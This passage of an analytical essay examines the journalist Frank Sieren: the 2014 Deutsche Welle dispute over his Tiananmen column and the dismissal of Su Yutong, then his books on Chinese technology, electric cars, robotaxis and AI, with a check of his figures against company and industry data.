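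American records had also been public for years, including those in the National Security Archive's *Tiananmen Square, 1989*. Sieren's doubt is reasonable only for certain questions, above all the number of dead. Deutsche Welle's *Revolutionary road* (2009) had said that the crackdown killed at least a few hundred people and possibly a few thousand. Uncertainty about the death toll doesn't make the event itself uncertain. Chang also noted that Sieren contradicts himself by saying we can't know what happened and then judging its place in history.

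Chang disputes the "passing lapse" description by pointing to the continuity of party rule, from the campaign against "rightists" in the 1950s through the Cultural Revolution to the secret police methods of 2014. He sees June 4 as one example of how the party treats opposition. This responds directly to Sieren, who had asked readers to distinguish someone who kills once from a serial killer.

Chang's last objection is that it is unfair to credit the peaceful outcome in East Germany to the mood of party leaders, when ordinary East Germans had risked their lives. He overstates Sieren's claim, but the protesters are strangely absent from the column. East Germans had been demonstrating against the Beijing massacre since June 1989. According to *drumming for china*, a page on the East German revolution, the secret police broke up three marches to the Chinese embassy, and opponents of the regime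 then drummed for several days in an East Berlin church. Christian Führer, a Leipzig pastor, later told DW that he and his friends had feared a "Chinese solution" in East Germany.

### The right to forget

Sieren answered within about a week in a column whose title translates as "Fairness Instead of Anger". He wrote that many Chinese wanted to forget the massacre and that consumption appealed to them more than memories. He argued that forgetting is also a freedom and that nobody should take it away.

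Sieren was right that many Chinese avoided the subject. Chang (2014), in *Without the Right to Remember There Can Be No Freedom to Forget*, concedes this but attributes it to fear and a sense that resistance is futile. Nobody can measure how many people want to forget something they aren't allowed to discuss. Chang had also sat in party propaganda meetings and seen how nervous officials became before each anniversary, so they evidently didn't think people had forgotten.

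His stronger point is about the word "freedom". People are free to forget if they can choose between commemorating and forgetting. Police in China arrested people for attending a commemoration in a private home, while nobody was forced to remember, so Sieren was defending a freedom nobody was threatening. Sieren did say that one can't forbid people to commemorate, but the Chinese government was forbidding it.

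In another reply, Sieren explained what he had meant by exaggeration. Chang (2014), in *How Brainwashing Works in China*, quotes him as objecting to headlines about the party's "unprecedented brainwashing" of the Chinese. Those headlines were about China in 2014, but his column had accused the West of exaggerating the events of 1989. It's odd that he didn't use a better example, the common belief that soldiers massacred students inside the Square itself.

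Sieren also argued that people could get around internet censorship "easily and cheaply" with a VPN, software that routes traffic through another country. Chang replied that VPNs often broke down and could get their users arrested, and that many people were afraid to use even free ones. Chang quotes a Chinese commentator who compared Sieren's argument to saying that the Berlin Wall was no big deal because East Germans could dig tunnels. Sieren was probably right about determined, educated city dwellers, but censorship works well enough if most people don't bother to get around it.

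Sieren did better on terminology. He preferred to call China "authoritarian" rather than "totalitarian" because its society had become so much more open. Chang (2014) answers in *Lies Not a Part of Diversity of Views* that people who use the milder word usually want to please the Chinese government. That's unfair, because many political scientists who are very critical of the party also call China "authoritarian".

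By then the tone had turned nasty. According to Chang, Sieren suggested that Chang wanted to stay in the spotlight and that the artist Ai Weiwei's agent profited from Ai's persecution. Martin-Liao had already accused Sieren of a "kowtow to his patron" and pointed to a media company in Beijing. The New York Times reported that Sieren's business partner ran this company, China Media Management, that DW was one of its clients, and that Sieren helped organise a German-Chinese media summit with the state-controlled *Global Times*. DW should have told its readers about these ties, but they don't prove that anyone influenced what Sieren wrote.

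The charge that Sieren was too lenient doesn't depend on his motives. He asked for Western standards of proof but then accepted one East German official's recollection that Jiang was shaken. He gave the benefit of the doubt to the Chinese leaders but not to the reporters who had covered the killings.

### DW and Su Yutong

DW published Chang's first two rebuttals but declined the next two, which China Change published in English on 30 August. DW ran three articles by Sieren, including the last one in the exchange on its site. Its spokesman, Johannes Hoffmann, cited the exchange as proof that the broadcaster wanted a broad dialogue. The exchange was evidence of openness, but weaker evidence than it seemed, because DW had declined two of Chang's articles.

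Martin-Liao had meanwhile organised an open letter to DW's director general, Peter Limbourg, with 71 co-signers, including the former student leaders Wang Dan and Wu'er Kaixi. Su Yutong, who had worked for DW since fleeing China in 2010, signed a petition against the articles and objected to the column at a staff meeting. On Twitter she shared an edited picture of Sieren on top of the tanks and published accounts of internal meetings at which managers had supposedly told the Chinese service to tone down its coverage.

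On 19 August DW told her that her contract would end on 31 December, and it soon stopped using her services altogether. DW said that she had spread confidential information and publicly criticised a colleague, despite repeated requests to stop. It denied any political motive. Hoffmann said that no company in the world would tolerate such tweets.

Su disputed this. In a report by the International Federation of Journalists, published by IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, she said managers had never warned her. She said the programme director, Gerda Meuer, had called her unsuitable for the new direction of the Chinese service, and pointed out that she was dismissed a day after Wu'er Kaixi protested at DW's headquarters. But her e-mail to the media watchdog iMediaEthics, reported in *Freelancer fired for tweets, said German broadcaster 'whitewashed' Tiananmen Square*, partly supports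 DW. In it she admits that the programme director had told her to keep the matter confidential, and says she published it anyway because it was a public issue.

Su also gave two versions of what Limbourg had told the staff. In the *New York Times*, she recalled him mentioning a visit to China's ambassador and telling the staff to be less critical. She told the journalists' federation that he didn't want only negative reports and had asked for some positive ones. An editor could reasonably ask for some positive reports, but mentioning the ambassador alongside that request was unwise at best.

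The Platform of European Memory and Conscience's *Remembering the Tiananmen massacre, Platform appeals for return of journalist standards* (2014) condemned an "apparent political decision", but its only evidence was Su's quote in the *New York Times*. The German branch of Reporters Without Borders (2014) was more careful, saying it was extremely worried that the dismissal had to do with DW's new approach to China. It was also concerned because DW had announced in early September that it would work with CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster. In May, CCTV had shown a forced confession by Gao Yu, a 70-year-old journalist who wrote for DW and was in detention.

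DW probably had a valid disciplinary reason for dismissing Su and may also have had a political one. Either way, the decision was DW's, and neither Su nor the press freedom groups accused Sieren of requesting it.

Su and others took their complaint to the German parliament, which held a hearing on DW in March 2015. In April a Beijing court sentenced Gao Yu to seven years in prison, and Limbourg suspended the talks with CCTV. Su praised him for this in a statement published by the Independent Chinese PEN Center, *Wise decision of Director-General of DW to halt cooperation with CCTV*. She was still preparing to sue DW over her dismissal.

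## How did Sieren's writing turn to Chinese technology and AI, and how well do the claims hold up?

Sieren's earlier books were mostly about China's bargaining power, money and demand for raw materials. *Zukunft? China!* (2018) gave technology a more prominent place. Its second chapter, on artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies, and its third, on cars, fill about 80 of the book's roughly 360 pages.

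In *Der China Code*, Sieren argued that Chinese companies got their technology from foreigners, who traded it for access to the Chinese market. By 2018 he was describing a country that invents things itself. He writes that China has the best high-speed trains and leads in mobile payment and face recognition. Shenzhen alone had 16,000 electric buses, while no German city had a fleet worth mentioning. He still counts forced technology transfer, patent violations and political trials whose verdicts are fixed in advance among China's problems.

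### An admission in 2018

In the preface, Sieren blames his excessive caution about China's rise on his Cold War schooling and on clichés that the Chinese could copy but not develop anything, that they were an obedient mass without creative minds, and that China would never be more than the world's factory. He had long doubted that the government could awaken young people's ambition.

This admission doesn't fit his record very well, though few commentators admit such mistakes. In 2005 he had already forecast 150 years of high growth for China and the irrevocable decline of the West. He had specifically underestimated Chinese inventiveness, and the clichés explain that much better than they explain a general error about speed.

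He may then have overcorrected. He writes that he sees little reason why China's economy could not one day be twice as large as America's. At market exchange rates, it was about two thirds as large in 2018, rose to about three quarters in 2021, and fell back below two thirds by 2024. American inflation and a weaker yuan explain part of the fall, and he gave no date, but China was no closer to his forecast in 2024 than in 2018.

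Sieren also claims that China has no foreign debt, but Chinese borrowers owed foreigners about 1.7 trillion dollars at the end of 2017. He probably meant that China owns more abroad than it owes.

### Robotaxis, trains and helmets

Three years later, Sieren published *Shenzhen* (2021), a book about a single city. About 150 of its 400 pages are in the chapters on surveillance and networks, and another 36 are about people who "make machines human". The subtitle describes the city as between creativity and control. According to its heading, the surveillance chapter is about people who balance security and freedom. That description is generous, because residents of Shenzhen can decide which apps to use but have no free elections or independent courts through which to limit what the state collects about them.

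His articles for China.Table in these years vary a lot in quality. In one, Sieren reports on a video by the Chinese start-up AutoX that shows a robotaxi driving itself through rush-hour traffic. Under a headline about AutoX leaving its competitors behind, he concludes that a car that can cope there can cope anywhere. But a company chooses which trip to publish, so one good trip is little evidence of how often the car fails. AutoX didn't stay ahead either, and by 2025 the big Chinese robotaxi operators were Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide.

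Sieren offers a useful corrective in another article, on the Table.Media site, reporting that several Chinese electric carmakers rely on chips from the American company Nvidia for their semi-autonomous driving systems, and that China can't yet do without such imports. In April 2023, two years before *Der Auto-Schock*, Sieren rightly called the Shanghai motor show the moment of truth for German carmakers, who had come with too few new models.

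*China to go* (2023) is a collection of a hundred short pieces, which Sieren says he wrote partly for the TikTok generation. In one, he tells how Germany developed the Transrapid magnetic train but only China put it into regular service, in Shanghai. He also reports an April 2023 plan for a much faster train in a vacuum tube between Shanghai and Hangzhou, to open in 2035. He calls the announcement a breakthrough and adds that the Chinese are known for keeping such plans. The new line may succeed, but the Chinese government approved a magnetic line between the same two cities in 2006, and it was never built.

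Sieren is more careful in his piece on "China's mind readers". Researchers at Beijing Jiaotong University fitted 15 male students with sensor helmets and showed them pictures on a screen. An AI system analysed their brain waves and raised an alarm when a pornographic picture appeared, even for only half a second. It was 80 percent accurate. Sieren notes that the team had published in a Chinese journal and that the work had not yet been evaluated internationally.

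He thinks similar devices might one day help stroke patients who can't speak, but that the Chinese state might also use them for censorship or to test people's loyalty to the party. He asks how people can keep their autonomy once companies and governments can influence the brain.

The title is still an overstatement, because recognising a strong reaction to one kind of picture is a long way from reading thoughts. Among the positive uses, Sieren also lists an alarm that goes off when a known sex offender thinks about a crime. Even a far more accurate helmet would raise many false alarms, since thinking about a crime is much more common than committing one.

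### Engineers or subsidies?

In *Der Auto-Schock* (2025), Sieren tries to explain why German carmakers lost so much ground in China so quickly. He emphasizes clever Chinese engineers, customers who are open to new technology, and a state that helps companies innovate with more than grants. He argues that state subsidies and stolen technology are not the main problem. He describes how the engineers skipped the difficult combustion engine and went straight to cheap, highly connected electric cars.

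His best witness is Dietmar Voggenreiter, who used to run Audi's business in China. Voggenreiter recalls that in the early 2010s some Audi engineers thought one or another Chinese manufacturer might catch up within 10 to 15 years. They were roughly right about the timing, but the Chinese manufacturers' strength in electric cars and software surprised them. Voggenreiter also remembers a senior Chinese politician who predicted, in about 2007, sales of ten million cars in 2010 and twenty million in 2020. The Audi managers thought the politician was losing touch with reality. Chinese buyers went on to buy almost 14 million passenger cars in 2010 and about 20 million in 2020.

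Other experts agree with parts of the explanation. In Table.Media's *Third markets* (2026), Tu Le, who runs a consultancy on the Chinese car market, names speed, price and software as the Chinese strengths. In a conversation that Porsche published in July 2025, Professor Han says Chinese companies use their home market as a test field, introducing new features early and improving them with what they learn from drivers. But Han thinks they need a little more time to reach European quality, whereas Sieren already finds their cars better designed and equipped than German ones and just as safe.

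Sieren is probably right about stolen technology. The state companies FAW and SAIC had the closest access to Western know-how through their joint ventures with Volkswagen and others, but the most successful newcomers are private companies such as BYD and Xiaomi. German engineers' knowledge of combustion engines was also of limited use for batteries and software.

The account of China skipping the combustion engine is too simple, though. Springer Professional, a trade website, points out that Chinese companies are also catching up in combustion cars and now sell them worldwide. It attributes this to a pragmatic approach that doesn't favour one technology, along with ample raw materials and labour.

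Sieren's case is weakest on subsidies. He concedes that they exist, especially during the rollout of a new technology, and that local companies have an advantage. But he stresses that foreign manufacturers also get tax breaks and cheap land, and that the buyer subsidy applies to every manufacturer's electric cars.

That leaves out the condition that, between 2016 and 2019, a car in practice qualified for the subsidy only if its battery came from a supplier on a government list. The list excluded the big Korean and Japanese battery makers, so carmakers turned to Chinese suppliers such as CATL, which is now the world's largest. Foreign carmakers that wanted the subsidy therefore had to help build up the Chinese battery industry.

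Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2024 that the Chinese state had supported its electric car industry with about 230 billion dollars between 2009 and 2023. In October 2024, after a year's investigation, the European Commission imposed extra duties on Chinese electric cars to offset cheap loans, land and batteries. The extra duty was 17 percent for BYD and 35.3 percent for SAIC.

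Kennedy's figures also partly support Sieren. State support per car fell from almost 14,000 dollars in 2018 to less than 5,000 in 2023, while sales kept growing, so subsidies alone can't explain the recent success. They probably mattered most in the early years, when they created enough demand for companies to learn how to build good batteries cheaply. In this case the subsidies paid for much of the innovation, though Sieren treats the two as rival explanations.

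Prices are also low for a reason that has little to do with ingenuity: China has far too many carmakers, and they have been fighting a ruinous price war. In July 2025 the consultancy AlixPartners expected only 15 of 129 Chinese brands of electric and hybrid cars to be financially viable by 2030.

### Checking the figures

Some figures in the preface of *Der Auto-Schock* contradict each other. Sieren writes that BYD sold 1.2 million electric cars in the first half of 2025, or 200,000 a month. A few sentences later, he puts BYD's monthly sales at well over 350,000, which would be more than 2.1 million in half a year.

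Plug-in hybrids, which have a combustion engine as well as a battery that can be charged from a socket, explain most of the gap. BYD's sales reports for the six months add up to about 2.15 million vehicles, or 358,000 a month, of which only about 1.02 million were purely electric. The monthly figure therefore includes hybrids, while the half-year figure seems to leave them out, and Sieren or an editor may have turned 1.02 into 1.2. The growth rate of "over thirty percent" belongs to the total including hybrids, because purely electric sales grew by about 41 percent.

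Sieren compares BYD's 350,000 cars a month, which include hybrids, with about 70,000 electric cars at Volkswagen, where he doesn't count hybrids. On those figures BYD seems to lead by five to one, but the lead is a bit more than two to one if one counts only purely electric cars at both companies.

He repeats this confusion when he writes about Europe. He is impressed that the BYD Seal U came third in European electric car sales in May 2025, ahead of Volkswagen's models, but Europeans bought the Seal U mainly as a plug-in hybrid. The EU's extra duties apply only to purely electric cars, so BYD had a good reason to push its hybrids. BYD's success in Europe therefore doesn't support his view that Chinese electric cars can win there despite the duties as strongly as he thinks.

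Several other figures in the preface are also doubtful:

| Figure in the preface | Figure from company or industry reports |
|---|---|
| Europe: 1.5 million electric cars from January to June 2025, but 1.6 million from January to May | about 1.2 million purely electric cars from January to June; the 1.6 million includes hybrids |
| Volkswagen's electric sales in Europe: up 47 percent in the first half of 2025 | up 47 percent worldwide and almost 90 percent in Europe |
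| Xiaomi: over 200,000 cars in the first half of 2025 | about 157,000 |
| Chery: 1.4 million cars exported in 2024 | about 1.14 million |

The first chapter gives Audi's 2024 profit margin as 4.6 percent and, a few lines later, as 6 percent. Some of these errors are surely slips made in haste. But most of the errors in the table make the Chinese look stronger or the Germans weaker, and a sceptical editor should have caught them.

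The corrected figures still support his main point. Porsche sold about 21,000 cars in China in the first half of 2025, and Xiaomi, which had been selling cars for little more than a year, sold more than seven times as many. By Sieren's figures, the German premium brands together had less than 2 percent of the Chinese electric car market in 2024.

### Do Huawei's cars drive themselves?

Sieren mocks a *WirtschaftsWoche* cover story that hailed Volkswagen's self-driving van, the ID. Buzz AD, as a German car miracle. Volkswagen was testing the van in Hamburg and planned to sell 10,000 by 2030. He writes that Huawei already had about 400,000 cars on the road in 2024, and that they drive only at level 3 for regulatory reasons but "in fact" manage level 4.

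The levels describe what the human still has to do. According to the German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), a level 2 car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch it constantly. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain situations, but the driver must take over on request. At level 4, the car needs no human within set conditions, so it must also handle problems safely on its own.

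Huawei's customers weren't even driving at level 3 when Sieren wrote this. The Chinese authorities approved the first two level 3 models only in December 2025, for limited use on certain roads in Beijing and Chongqing. Until then, drivers of ordinary cars with Huawei's system had to watch the road all the time. In April 2025, after three students died in a Xiaomi car that had been driving with its assistance system on, the authorities told carmakers to stop advertising such systems as autonomous driving.

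Perhaps Sieren means that the system is good enough for level 4 and that only the law prevents its use at that level. That may be true on many trips, but level 4 depends on how the system handles the rare cases in which something goes wrong. A car that needs help once in a thousand kilometres can feel perfect to its owner and still be far too dangerous to run without a driver. The preface gives no figures on how often drivers had to step in, which Sieren would need to support the claim.

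He also compared Volkswagen's van with the wrong vehicles. The van is meant to carry passengers without a driver, so its Chinese rivals are robotaxis, not Huawei's private cars. Baidu's robotaxis would have supported his point about Germany better, because they gave about 2.2 million driverless rides in the second quarter of 2025, while Volkswagen was still testing.

But it wouldn't have supported his larger claim that China is the "undisputed" world leader in AI-based driving. The American company Waymo was giving about 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, more than Baidu. In March, Table.Media's *Autonomous driving* (2025) described China as only "on the cusp" of moving from experiments to large-scale use. China was clearly one of the two leaders, and well ahead of Germany.

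### AI in China, America and Europe

In 2018 Sieren wrote that China was leading in AI together with the United States. He was right about which two countries would matter, but less accurate in putting them level, because American companies led in the large language models that came to dominate the field. Chinese developers have since narrowed that gap. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* reports that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, beat OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are still American. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail them by some months.

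Sieren's main contribution on Europe's chances is a two-part interview with the German AI researcher Hans Uszkoreit, from around mid-2023. In his introduction, Sieren promises that it will explain why Europeans can fill a large gap and where ChatGPT is weak. Uszkoreit sounded more frustrated in a later interview, Table.Media's *DeepSeek* (2025), complaining that Germany spreads its money over 20 AI centres, none of which can build a really big system. Fabian Peltsch, not Sieren, conducted that interview, according to Table.Media's *Editorial_03.02.2025* (2025).

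Sieren doesn't appear to have written about AI safety or alignment, apart from a remark in *China to go* that taming the risks of AI is a task for all countries.

He has written more about surveillance, but he is sometimes too quick to let Chinese officials have the last word. In *Der Auto-Schock* he mentions German worries that Chinese cars might collect data or be switched off remotely. He responds by quoting the *Global Times*, a state-controlled newspaper with which he had once helped organise a media summit. The quotation dismisses the worries as the unease of an old system and says that Westerners really fear losing their dominance. That may be true of some Western politicians, but it doesn't explain who can access the cars' data and controls. The digital expert Rebecca Arcesati told Table.Media that data security in Chinese cars was still largely unresolved and that the cars could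 potentially spy in Germany. Critics accused Sieren of being too lenient over Tiananmen in 2014, and that complaint has some force here too.

### Sieren in 2026

Sieren was still giving talks on the subject in autumn 2026. Schwarzwälder Bote's interview *Frank Sieren über den Auto-Schock* (2026) announced one for 12 October in Inzlingen, near the Swiss border, a village to which he has close ties. In the interview, which also ran in the Stuttgarter Zeitung, he says that one can watch the Porsche brand burning up in China. According to the wording of the article's web address, he also dismisses the protection plans of Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron as whistling in the cellar, a German phrase for hiding one's fear. He had used the same phrase in *Der Auto-Schock* about a Volkswagen manager's hopes for self-driving cars.

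Sieren has opposed protectionism for some time. In the book he argues that the EU uses tariffs to protect companies that don't want protection, and consumers who like cheap Chinese cars. The carmakers' opposition to the tariffs is weaker evidence than he suggests, because they feared Chinese retaliation against their business in China, and their interests there may differ from those of parts suppliers in Germany.

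The European Commission has moved towards the methods that Sieren described twenty years ago as the concubine economy. According to a Bundestag paper, the Commission's proposed Industrial Accelerator Act would attach conditions on jobs, local production and technology transfer to large foreign investments in industries such as cars. If Chinese carmakers want to build in Europe badly enough, this might work for the same reason it worked in China. Europe's bargaining position is weaker, though, because its car market is smaller and its governments compete with one another for factories.

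Volkswagen hasn't given up on China either. At the 2026 Beijing motor show, it announced more than 20 new electric models for the year and AI agents for its cars (Bork, 2026, *VW Launches AI Offensive in China*). "We are back," said its chief executive, Oliver Blume. Whether he is right will depend on sales, but Volkswagen is now at least trying to compete on software and development speed, which Sieren had accused German carmakers of neglecting.
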